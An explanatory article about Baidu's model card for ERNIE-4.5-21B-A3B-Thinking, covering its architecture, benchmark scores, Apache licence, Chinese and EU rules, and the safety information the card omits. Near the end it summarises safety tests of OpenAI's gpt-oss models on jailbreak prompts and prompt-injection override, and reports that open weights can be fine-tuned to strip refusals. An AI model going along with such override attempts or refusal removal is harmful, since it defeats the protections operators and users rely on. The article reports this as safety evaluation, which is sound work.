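# Baidu's Model Card for ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-Thinking (September 2025)

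## What the model card says about the model and its abilities

ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-Thinking is a language model that Baidu, the Chinese search company, released in September 2025. It has open weights, which means that anyone can download and run its parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, though the training data and code may stay private. It is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Baidu calls this "thinking". In the rest of the name, "ERNIE-4.5" is the model family, "21B" means that the model has 21 billion parameters, and "A3B" means that it uses 3 billion of them for any one token. A token is the unit of text, a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes.

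A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe what it is, what it can do and how people should use it. Baidu's card for ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-Thinking is short, and more than half of it is commands and code for running the model. The same text appears on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and on AI Studio, Baidu's platform for developers.

Baidu announced the model on 9 September 2025 at WAVE SUMMIT, its developer conference. In the press release, Baidu (2025) led with ERNIE X1.1, a closed reasoning model available only through Baidu's chatbot, app and cloud platform, and reported figures for it, such as a 34.8% gain in factuality over its predecessor. Baidu covered the open model in a short passage near the end, calling its performance "close to leading large-scale models" without giving scores.

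### The three claimed improvements

According to the card, Baidu spent three months extending the reasoning of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, an earlier model of the same size that answers without writing out long reasoning steps. Baidu claims the new model performs much better on reasoning tasks, uses tools efficiently, and understands long texts better. The reasoning tasks include logic, mathematics, science, coding, text generation, and academic tests that usually require human expertise.

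Baidu says the model's context, the amount of text it can handle at once, is "128K" tokens, or 131,072 (128 × 1,024). VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared this to a 300-page book. The card for Baidu's earlier model, *ERNIE-4.5-21B*, lists the same figure. Baidu claims that the new model makes better use of its context, but none of the scores that VentureBeat reported from the release measures this.

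In a note below the claims, Baidu says this version thinks at greater length and strongly recommends it for highly complex reasoning. The extra thinking takes time and computing power, and it adds little on easy questions.

The card does not describe the method or data Baidu used to produce the gains. It labels the model's stage as post-training, the training that follows the first pass over large amounts of text and shapes how a model answers and behaves. VentureBeat wrote that the work combined supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with reinforcement learning (training by reward) on data chosen for reasoning.

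### The configuration table

The most exact part of the card is a table of eight entries.

| Entry | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Text | The model reads and writes text only |
| Training stage | Post-training | Baidu trained it further after the first pass |
| Parameters, total / active | 21B / 3B | Each token uses about a seventh of the model |
| Layers | 28 | Each token goes through 28 rounds of processing |
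| Attention heads, query / key-value | 20 / 4 | These relate a token to earlier ones; five query heads share one key-value head |
| Text experts, total / active | 64 / 6 | Each token passes through 6 of 64 sub-networks |
| Shared experts | 2 | Every token passes through both |
| Context length | 131,072 | The most tokens the model can handle at once |

The entries on experts describe a mixture of experts (MoE), in which a layer holds many smaller sub-networks, the experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A "dense" model instead uses all of its parameters for every token. Here the router selects 6 of 64 experts, or about 9%, and two shared experts also process every token. The model uses 3 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token, or about 14%. This share is higher than 9% because some parts of the model, such as the shared experts and the attention heads, run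 every time.

This design reduces computation. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter for each token. With 3 billion active parameters, this model performs about 6 billion operations per token, compared with about 42 billion for a dense model with 21 billion parameters.

Using only some of the experts for each token does not reduce the memory the model needs. The router may send one token to experts 3 and 17 and the next to experts 40 and 58, and its choices aren't known in advance, so all 64 experts must stay in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). Baidu's sample code loads the parameters in a format that takes two bytes each, so 21 billion parameters take about 42 GB. Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5* collection on Hugging Face lists 22 billion, which would take 44 GB. Either way, the model fits on the single 80 GB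 GPU that Baidu asks for in the card. *baidu/ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-PT*, from the widely used model-serving program vLLM, gives the same hardware for the earlier model of this size.

As the model works through a text, it uses some of the remaining 38 GB or so to store a record of every token so far. The record holds two sets of numbers for each key-value head in each layer. The model card doesn't give the size of a head, but if it is 128 numbers, a common choice, each token takes 2 × 28 × 4 × 128 numbers at two bytes each. This is about 57 kilobytes per token, or 7.5 GB for a full context of 131,072 tokens. If Baidu had given each of the 20 query heads its own key-value head, one full-length text would need nearly 38 GB, about all the remaining memory.

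People with smaller machines can compress the parameters. At four bits each, the 21 billion parameters take about 10.5 GB, though quality may suffer. VentureBeat quoted one user who ran an 8-bit version on "modest hardware" at 90 tokens per second.

### Instructions for running the model

Baidu gives instructions for running the model with vLLM, Hugging Face's transformers library, and FastDeploy, Baidu's own tool for running models as a service. Baidu had published two sets of weights for the earlier model, one for PaddlePaddle, its own machine-learning framework, and one for PyTorch, the framework most researchers use. For this model it released a single set in the format the wider community uses, and it writes that tools for both frameworks "are expected to" load it.

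The FastDeploy command sets the context length to the full 131,072 tokens and allows up to 32 requests at once. By the estimate above, a single 80 GB GPU can hold only about five full-length texts, so it can handle 32 requests at once only if most are much shorter. The command also turns on two parsers, one to separate the model's written-out reasoning from its answer and one to pick out requests for tools. Both are named "ernie_x1", which suggests that the open model shares an output format with Baidu's closed X1 line.

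The model card then gives an example of function calling. A user asks about the weather in Beijing, and the developer includes a description of a function called "get_weather", which takes a location and a unit of temperature. The model cannot look up the weather itself, but it can produce a structured request that names the function and fills in "Beijing". The developer's software then runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to write its reply. The card shows only the initial request sent to the model, not the model's response.

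The card's example code for the transformers library limits the output to 1,024 tokens, including the intermediate steps, which fits badly with the rest of the card. That may be enough for the sample question, which asks for a short introduction to language models. It is very likely too little for a hard mathematical problem, the kind of task for which Baidu recommends the model, and the output would then stop before reaching an answer. By comparison, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on another Chinese reasoning model, compares models with thinking budgets of 32K to 100K tokens. A user who copies Baidu's example and gets poor results on hard problems should first raise the limit.

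The card ends with the licence, Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, and a request to cite the *ERNIE 4.5 Technical Report*. A technical report is a longer paper describing how a developer built and tested a model. The earlier model's card has the same citation, and VentureBeat said the paper describes those earlier variants, so it probably doesn't cover the three months of later work. The card has no section on training data or limitations, and it includes no safety evaluation, which would test whether the model gives harmful, false or biased output or has dangerous abilities.

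### The benchmark scores

The model card's only evidence of the model's abilities is an image of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Its scores depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets at each question, how many tokens it may use for thinking, and who or what grades the answers. The card's text gives neither these settings nor the scores.

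VentureBeat read several scores off the image. The model scored 89.8 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, which owner, pet and drink belong to each house in a row. It scored 87.77 on BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), a selection of difficult tasks from a larger collection, such as evaluating logical expressions and tracking objects as people swap them. It scored 86.5 on WritingBench, which tests many kinds of writing and is graded by a language model. VentureBeat gave only rounded results for two tests of short programming tasks, over 90 on HumanEval+ and over 80 on MBPP.

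The weakest result is 49.06 on ChineseSimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese. The test mostly measures how many facts a model has stored, and a model of 21 billion parameters has less capacity for them than the largest ones. Longer thinking helps with puzzles that include all the information needed to solve them, but it cannot supply a date or name that the model never retained. VentureBeat took the score as a sign that Baidu had traded general multilingual performance for reasoning, which is doubtful because Chinese is one of the two languages that Baidu lists for the model.

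Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only rival from the chart that VentureBeat names. VentureBeat reports that Baidu's model trailed Gemini slightly on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), BFCL and MUSR, and led on WritingBench and IF-Eval (following precise instructions). BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, tests the skill in Baidu's weather example and is the only reported score that bears on the card's claim about tools. MUSR tests reasoning over short stories such as murder mysteries. VentureBeat mistakenly describes both as scientific question answering. Overall, VentureBeat was less favorable than Baidu, placing the model below the top American models of the time but praising its efficiency.

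A lead on WritingBench is weak evidence of general strength, because the test can rank models oddly. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on a rival family of models called Ling 2.0, gives a score of 87.22 for Ling-flash-2.0, the middle one of the three Ling models, compared with 80.53 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a low thinking setting and 77.07 for the main version of GPT-5.

### Outside tests

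The known outside tests of ability all concern the earlier, non-thinking version. The most useful comparison comes from the Ling developers, who ran that version on ZebraLogic four times per question and reported an average success rate of 46.98. Baidu's chart gives the thinking version 89.8, which would mean that the new training nearly doubled the score. A large improvement is believable, because training in reasoning evidently helps on this test. Ling-mini-2.0, which also answers without a separate thinking mode but had extensive training of that kind, scored 80.20 in the same comparison. The size of the gain is much less certain, because the two numbers come from different testers, Baidu's settings are unknown, and the Ling developers were measuring a competitor.

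The model card gives no BFCL score for Baidu's earlier model because, according to a footnote, that model cannot call functions. Tool support is therefore new in the Thinking version, whether or not "efficient" is the right word for it.

In the Ling results, Baidu's earlier model had the highest score of the five models compared, 85.38, on C-Eval, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in Chinese. Unless the later training did a lot of damage, poor Chinese does not explain the low ChineseSimpleQA score.

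Aung, Montalan and colleagues (2026), in *BURMESE-SAN*, tested the earlier version on Burmese, a language that Baidu does not list for it. It scored 17.70 out of 100 overall, with 72.24 on translation and zero on causal reasoning, inference, question answering and sentiment. It would be wrong to apply these scores to the Thinking model, because thinking can make a large difference on this benchmark. A 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, similar in design to Baidu's model, scored 25.62 without thinking and 53.54 with it.

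### How the card changed

Baidu has edited the card since the release, and one edit removed what looks like an error. The Chinese copy of *ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-Thinking* on GitCode, a Chinese site for sharing code and models, has an extra row in the configuration table that lists 64 vision experts, six of them active. Vision experts process images, but the table's first row gives the model's modality as text. VentureBeat also reported the 64 vision experts in September 2025.

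The row also appears in an English copy of Baidu's card that Unsloth, a company that compresses open models, published with its own version. Featherless' *unsloth/ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-Thinking* (2025), a hosting company's listing, dates a related copy from Unsloth to 10 September, one day after the announcement. Both copies with the row carry an older note on vLLM, in which Baidu describes the two parsers as still under development. The row no longer appears in the later text on Hugging Face, where Baidu tells users how to install the parsers. It is also missing from the AI Studio text and from a third party's backup, Hugging Face's *Iambackup/ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-Thinking*.

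Judging from the copies, the first English card probably had the row and Baidu later removed it. The date of the edit is also uncertain. Baidu's collection page says the model's files were last updated on 26 November 2025. Four other ERNIE 4.5 text models have the same date, so the update may have been part of a general cleanup, but the page does not show which files changed.

The row probably came from a shared template. It also appears in the cards of Baidu's earlier text-only model and of the base model behind it. In the base model's card, Baidu explains that it first trained on text and images together and then extracted the parameters that deal with text. The row does belong in the card of a sibling that processes images, Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5 VL 28B A3B PT*. That model has the same number of layers (28), heads and text experts (64) as the text models, but 28 billion parameters in total.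 The text models have 7 billion fewer, as one would expect if Baidu had left out the vision experts.

The row is relevant to VentureBeat's advice that data and infrastructure teams could save on hardware by deploying the vision and text experts separately or pruning the ones they did not need. If Baidu had already removed the vision experts, there would be none for those teams to deploy separately or prune.

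## The licence and the other rules on use

Baidu provides the ERNIE 4.5 models under the Apache License 2.0, which it says "permits commercial use, subject to its terms and conditions". The only other text in Baidu's terms is a copyright line, "Copyright (c) 2025 Baidu, Inc. All Rights Reserved." For everything else, users have to consult the licence itself and the law of the country concerned.

### What the Apache License allows and requires

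Baidu released the model under *The Apache License, Version 2.0*, which the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published in 2004. The licence gives anyone in the world free, perpetual and irrevocable permission to copy the model, change it and distribute it with or without changes. *Licence Profile*, an analysis of the licence in a legal journal, calls this grant far less ambiguous, at least under American law, than the one-line permission in earlier Apache licences.

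Baidu also licenses its patents, but only those that the model as released would necessarily infringe. A user who sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent loses the patent licence on the day the suit is filed. The copyright licence has no such clause, and a lawsuit over an unrelated patent affects neither licence.

Most of the conditions apply only when someone passes the model on. A law firm that trains the model further on its own contracts has no obligations to Baidu if it keeps the result on its own servers. If it sells the new version, it must include a copy of the licence, mark the files it changed and keep Baidu's copyright and attribution notices. It may release its version under its own terms, even closed ones, and doesn't have to publish the contracts. It may not use Baidu's product names, except to describe where the model came from.

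Baidu provides the model "as is", with no warranty that it works, suits any purpose or does not infringe other people's rights. The lack of a warranty against infringement matters because the model card does not describe the training data. If a publisher sues a user because the model reproduced a copyrighted text, the licence gives the user no claim against Baidu. Baidu also excludes liability for damages, except where the law imposes it, for instance after deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

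The Foundation wrote the licence for software, and it fits model weights imperfectly. It distinguishes the "source" form, which a programmer would choose for making changes, from the "object" form, which a computer runs. Developers can change a model by training its weights further, but to rebuild it they would need the training data and code, which the licence does not require Baidu to publish. Many countries have also not settled whether copyright protects weights. If it does not, people may not need copyright permission to use them, and Baidu would have trouble enforcing the licence's conditions.

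"All Rights Reserved" does not cancel the grant, though it seems to contradict it. An owner who licenses a work still owns it and keeps any rights the licence does not grant, such as the trademark rights here. The phrase survives from a 1910 treaty among countries in the Americas, under which authors had to state that their rights were reserved to get protection abroad. In the Foundation's older version 1.1 of the licence, which O'Reilly's *The Apache License, v1.1 and v2.0* reprints, "All rights reserved" stands directly above the permission to use and redistribute. Baidu's card for a much larger model, *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B-PT*, has the same line, so it is probably a stock footer.

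### No banned uses and no recall

The card has no acceptable-use policy or list of banned uses, and neither does the Apache License. Baidu also cannot withdraw the weights. It could delete its own pages or release the next version on stricter terms, but people who already have the files could keep using and sharing them, including the user who posted a backup of the model on Hugging Face.

Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models from 2025, is much stricter. Users must follow a policy that bans, among other things, work on illegal weapons and malicious software. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission from Meta. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence and require the user to delete the model.

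The practical difference is smaller than it sounds. Meta cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines, so its policy deters companies that fear a lawsuit more than it deters criminals. Baidu gives up a legal claim against misuse, but illegal uses of its model are still illegal.

### Hosted versions

The Apache License governs the weights. People who use the model through a hosting company also have to accept that company's terms, and the company can raise its prices, filter answers or close an account. Haimaker.ai, for example, sells access to the model at $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. It limits each output to 65,536 tokens, half the model's context length.

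The same division applies to Baidu's chatbot and cloud platform, which have their own user agreements. The Apache License does not override those agreements for people who use an ERNIE model through Baidu's services, and downloading the weights does not mean agreeing to the chatbot's rules.

### Chinese law

China's main rules on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, have been in force since August 2023. They cover anyone who uses the technology to offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public there.

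A provider must prevent illegal content, protect users' personal information and sign a service agreement with registered users. If it finds a user breaking the law, it must act, for example by restricting or ending the service, and report the matter. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

On this wording, the duties fall on whoever operates a public service with the model. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on Baidu's weights is a provider, and so is Baidu when it runs its own chatbot. Publishing files for download does not clearly count as offering a service that generates content. Several of the duties would also make little sense for a publisher of weights, which has no accounts to close and sees no conversations.

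China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, eight days before Baidu announced the model. They require services to add labels that people can notice, such as a line of text saying that AI produced the content, and to put hidden labels in file metadata. These duties, too, fall mainly on services, including the platforms that spread the content. The model produces plain text, so the operator's software has to add the labels. Baidu does not mention labelling in the card, and a developer who follows its instructions to build a public service in China would have to add this step.

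### Whether the EU's rules cover the model

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates models as well as services. Since 2 August 2025 it has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission enforces these duties, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the law. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

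The Act does not exempt Baidu for being a Chinese company or for offering the model free of charge. The Commission considers that a developer who uploads a model to a public repository for download in the EU places it on the market there and counts as its provider, even when another company hosts the repository.

The Commission decides whether a model is general-purpose by looking at what it produces and how much computation its training used. Its indicative threshold is 10^23 arithmetic operations for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act itself sets a higher threshold of 10^25. Above that, the law presumes that a model matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties such as safety evaluations and incident reports. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same two figures.

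A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each training token, two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The Commission gives this formula for dense models and counts all their parameters. For Baidu's model, the 3 billion active parameters are the better figure, since the model uses only that many for each token. This also fits the Commission's more general method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. On this estimate, the model reaches the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 / (6 × 3 × 10^9), or about 5.6 trillion, training tokens.

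| Parameters counted | Tokens to reach 10^23 | Tokens to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion (active) | 5.6 trillion | 560 trillion |
| 21 billion (all) | 0.8 trillion | 79 trillion |

The model probably passes the lower threshold, but the card doesn't give the token count needed to check. The Commission lists token counts for six small language models, and five of them had about 10 trillion or more. With 10 trillion tokens, Baidu's model would reach 1.8 × 10^23.

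Baidu's model is very likely below the upper threshold. If it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the highest count on the Commission's list, the result would be about 6.5 × 10^23. Counting all 21 billion parameters would raise that to 4.5 × 10^24, still less than half of the threshold.

This estimate is rough. Baidu trained the underlying model on images as well as text, so the number of active parameters may have differed during that stage. The formula also omits some of the computation needed for long texts, and later reasoning training may have involved generating many practice answers. For the upper threshold, the Commission counts computation used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discarded, but for the lower one it counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Extra computation could push a total near 10^23 over the lower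 threshold, but to bring the total to 10^25 it would have to be more than ten times the computation needed to train on 36 trillion tokens.

The lower threshold is also not a strict rule. A model above it can fall outside the definition if it performs only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, and a model below it can qualify if it is unusually versatile. Baidu advertises this model for a wide range of tasks, which suggests that it is general-purpose, whatever the token count.

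### What the open-source exemption leaves

If the model is general-purpose but poses no systemic risk, Baidu may qualify for an exemption for open-source releases. The exemption removes three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU.

Two duties remain, because people can learn little about the training data from open weights. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

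The Apache License meets the exemption's condition on licences because it allows access, use, modification and distribution. A cap on the number of users, like Meta's, would disqualify a licence. Baidu could have added proportionate bans on uses that seriously endanger public safety without losing the exemption. Paid hosting is also compatible with the exemption, as long as the weights remain freely available.

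The condition on public information is less clearly met. The provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. According to the European Commission, information on use should cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and its limitations. Baidu's card covers all of these except limitations. Baidu can publish those elsewhere, so their absence from the card does not show a breach. Nor does the absence of the copyright policy and the training summary, which need not appear in a model card.

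Baidu may also have until 2 August 2027 to make the Thinking model comply, even though it came out in September 2025. That deadline applies to models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, and the Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Baidu had released the ERNIE 4.5 family by 21 July 2025, according to Hugging Face's documentation. If the earlier 21-billion-parameter model was available in the EU by then, the 2027 deadline should apply to the Thinking version too.

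### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models in the first year they applied. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to recall a model. Because the model's weights are open, a recall could stop Baidu from distributing it but would not remove the copies on other people's machines.

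The EU amended the AI Act shortly before these powers took effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the new prohibitions target systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images or similar material of people without their consent. They have little bearing on a model that produces only text.

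The amendment matters more to companies that build products on the model. The AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output as artificial in a machine-readable form. The EU gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months to comply, until 2 December 2026.

Companies that train the model further rarely take on the duties of a model provider. Under the Commission's test, they do so if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If they cannot know or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of 10^23 operations. For Baidu's model, this limit corresponds to about 1.9 trillion tokens, far more than a law firm's contracts would supply.

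## What the card omits about safety and what other evidence shows

Baidu's card omits training data, limitations, risks, bias, safety training and safety tests. It also lists no uses to avoid and no contact for reporting problems. Baidu may still have done safety work on the model, but a user who wants to know how it handles a dangerous request, or how often it invents facts, has to look elsewhere or test it.

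### The card against two checklists

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed model cards as documents of one or two pages with nine headings. It was a response to commercial systems, such as face recognition software, whose errors were discovered only after they had harmed people. One of its two sample cards covers a program that scores comments for toxicity. The program's first version did poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". An overall accuracy figure can hide such a fault, so the paper asks developers to break down their results by group.

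Baidu published its card on Hugging Face, whose help page *Model Cards* lists limitations, biases and training datasets among the things a card should describe. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* sets out every section.

| Item | Mitchell and colleagues | Hugging Face template | Baidu's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model type and licence | Yes | Yes | Given |
| Contact for questions | Yes | Yes | General links to GitHub, Discord and X |
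| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | One line recommending highly complex reasoning |
| Uses to avoid | Yes | Yes | Missing |
| Training data | Where possible | Yes | Missing |
| Measures to reduce risk | Yes | Yes | Missing |
| Test data and methods | Yes | Yes | Benchmark names in an image |
| Results by group or condition | Yes | Ideally | Missing |
| Bias, risks and limitations | Yes | Yes | Missing |
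| Tests for social harms | No separate heading | Optional | Missing |
| Environmental impact | No | Yes | Missing |
| Code for running the model | No | Yes | Given, for three tools |

Baidu filled in the parts that an engineer needs to run the model. Hugging Face's model card template divides the writing among a developer, a project organizer and a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer or ethicist who studies how technology affects society. The sociotechnic is responsible for bias and risks. Baidu's card looks much like one that engineers would write alone, though Hugging Face expects the developer to help with limitations too.

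Neither checklist is binding. Mitchell and colleagues let developers adapt the headings and ask only for basic details when training data is proprietary. If a developer cannot determine the risks, they ask it to state that it considered them and that they remain unknown. Under *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a set of criteria for open AI releases, a model card "should" cover risks and mitigations, but the only "must" is that the card itself have an open licence.

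Baidu could therefore have filled several of the gaps with a few sentences. For example, the model's low score on ChineseSimpleQA, the test of factual questions, already gave Baidu grounds for a warning to check the model's facts, which would have counted as a limitation.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI released a very similar model, gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, a month before Baidu's. It is also a text-only reasoning model with an Apache licence, and it has 20.9 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active. Its Hugging Face page resembles Baidu's, with highlights and setup commands but no safety section. The closest thing to a safety warning is a remark that the model's written-out reasoning is not meant for end users.

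But that page links to a separate document, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which also covers a larger model. OpenAI says there that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the training data and trained both models to refuse requests for things like illicit advice. It also reports safety results for each model.

| Test | What it measures | Result for gpt-oss-20b |
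|---|---|---|
| Standard disallowed content | Answers that are not unsafe, on simple requests | 94.7% to 100%, by category |
| Production benchmarks | The same, in longer and harder conversations | 65.6% to 95.1%, by category |
| StrongReject | The same, on prompts designed to defeat refusals | 96.0% to 98.2%, by category |
| Prompt injection hijacking | Keeping to the operator's rule when a user tries to override it | 63.9% |
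| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, without web access | 6.7% correct, 91.4% wrong |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes in answers | 79% on ambiguous questions, 89% on clear ones |

The bad results are the most useful to a company considering the model. The lowest production score, 65.6%, is for requests about nonviolent wrongdoing, so about a third of those answers were unsafe by OpenAI's standards. On SimpleQA, the model answered more than nine in ten questions wrongly and declined to answer only about 2%. A company that read this would connect the model to a search tool before using it to answer factual questions.

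Baidu's 49.06 on ChineseSimpleQA is less informative. If it is the share of correct answers, as is usual for this test, it doesn't separate false answers from questions the model didn't answer. The score also doesn't show that Baidu's model is more factual than OpenAI's, because the two tests use different questions.

OpenAI's document also has weaknesses. OpenAI tested its own models, and in the three tests for unsafe answers, language models graded the answers against OpenAI's policies. The document describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Its conclusions about biological, chemical and cyber risk are about the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model is probably less dangerous in these areas, but that is an inference from its size and weaker scores.

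OpenAI tells developers to filter or summarize its reasoning models' written-out reasoning, which may contain false or offensive material, before showing it to users. OpenAI chose not to train this reasoning to look acceptable, because developers can monitor honest reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The warning applies to Baidu's customers as well. Baidu explains how to separate the reasoning from the answer, but it doesn't say whether the reasoning is fit for users to see.

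### Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507

Alibaba's Qwen team publishes a reasoning model with 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active, and its card also has no section on risks, training data or safety tests. The results table has a heading called "Alignment", which in AI safety usually means making a model's aims and behavior match what people intend. The four tests under it measure how well the model follows instructions, how well it writes and how a judge rates its answers against other models' answers, so a model could do well on all four and still help someone write malicious software.

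On technical matters, the Qwen team tells users much more than Baidu does. It gives scores on 24 benchmarks for its own model and three others, along with the output limits it used. It also reports that accuracy on long texts falls from 99.6% at 4,000 tokens to 96.8% at 128,000 and 77.5% at a million. Baidu gives no such figures. The Qwen team also warns that its model can repeat itself endlessly and that the setting that reduces this may make it mix languages.

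Baidu appears to have based its card on Alibaba's card for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. Both open with the words "Over the past three months, we have continued to scale the thinking capability", followed by the name of the earlier model. They also share a note recommending the model for "highly complex reasoning tasks" and a sample question about language models. In the post *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, Willison (2025), a software developer who follows new models, dates the Qwen model's release to 30 July, about six weeks before Baidu's announcement.

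Baidu may have copied the figure of "three months" of work along with the sentence it borrowed, which makes the figure less certain. The borrowing may also partly explain why the card omits safety, since the text Baidu adapted had no safety section. It doesn't explain why Baidu left out the detailed results and advice on settings. Qwen's sample code allows 32,768 tokens of output for the same question that Baidu's code limits to 1,024.

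Baidu is therefore not the only company to omit safety information. The two other cards show that companies releasing models of this size in the same summer followed very different practices, but they are too few to establish how common the omission is among open models.

### What Baidu says elsewhere

Baidu gives some information about training in the card for its much larger ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B. There Baidu says that it trained the ERNIE 4.5 models after the first pass with a combination of three methods:

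- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely.
- Unified preference optimization (UPO) is Baidu's modified form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

All three can make a model safer, but whether they do depends on the data. The formula for DPO shows why. For each pair of answers, training reduces the quantity

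loss = −log σ(β × (*p* − *r*))

Here *p* is the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer since the start of DPO, and *r* is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the gap between *p* and *r* counts. The loss falls as *p* rises relative to *r*. The formula is the same whatever the reason an answer is preferred. DPO can teach a model to refuse to explain how to make a weapon, if the preferred answers are such refusals, or to write clearer summaries, if those are preferred. Baidu says only that it optimized its language models for general-purpose understanding and generation, so the names of the methods are not evidence of safety training.

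The same card includes a web search prompt that Baidu does not repeat for the Thinking model. In it, Baidu instructs the model to check whether its references are out of date, prefer authoritative sources and admit when it cannot supply the information. The prompt offers modest protection against false answers, but only when a developer adds it and supplies search results. Baidu gives no figures on how much it helps.

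In its *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a later and far larger model, Baidu writes that it filtered "low-quality and unsafe content" out of the training data. It does not define "unsafe" or give the amount removed. Baidu may well have filtered the data for ERNIE 4.5 in a similar way, but the statement covers only the newer model.

Baidu also says that ERNIE 5.0 went through the same post-training process as ERNIE 4.5, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It names reasoning, acting as an agent and following instructions as the tasks for reinforcement learning. Its introduction to the text tests lists factual knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, multilingual understanding, instruction following and agent tasks. Neither list includes safety, and the report has no section devoted to it. Baidu may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests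 as part of instruction following, but the description is too general to tell.

The *ERNIE 4.5 Technical Report* probably covers only the earlier versions. Any safety results in it would need to be repeated for the Thinking model, because further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless.

Baidu very likely has safety tools, because Chinese law makes it responsible for preventing illegal content in its own chatbot. But a company can meet that duty partly with software around the model that blocks certain questions and answers, and people who download the weights don't get that software. Company policy statements can show that Baidu has testing procedures, but not how this model performed.

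### Testing the model

Because the weights are open, anyone with a suitable computer can test the model without Baidu's help. BBQ, SimpleQA and StrongReject are public, so a user could run them on Baidu's model and on gpt-oss-20b with the same settings and graders. That would be fairer than comparing new results for Baidu's model with OpenAI's published numbers.

Safety tests have to use this exact model. OpenAI trained its two open models in much the same way, yet their results differ widely on some safety tests. In one, a developer told the model never to produce a certain phrase, and a user then tried to trick it into doing so. The larger model resisted 90.9% of the time and the smaller one 66.1%. Baidu's Thinking model differs from the earlier 21-billion-parameter version in training rather than size, and there is no reason to assume that a difference in training matters less. The outside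 results for the earlier version measured logic, exam knowledge and Burmese, which have little to do with safety.

Baidu does not say in the card whether the model refuses to answer or slants its answers on subjects that are sensitive in China. Political censorship should be tested separately, with the same questions in Chinese and English, since a model may answer differently in each. The test should also record the written-out reasoning, which may include facts missing from the answer. Testers should run the downloaded weights, because a hosting company may add filters or instructions that change the answers.

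### What developers of open models owe

OpenAI argues in its own document for thorough safety testing of open models, because a company cannot recall released weights and attackers can train them further to remove the model's refusals. OpenAI concludes that a developer should test both the version it releases and what a malicious user could turn it into.

OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, so that it stopped refusing. OpenAI then trained one version on web browsing and expert data about biological risks, and another on hacking challenges. Neither version reached OpenAI's "High" capability level. Three outside reviewers (the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined the method and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

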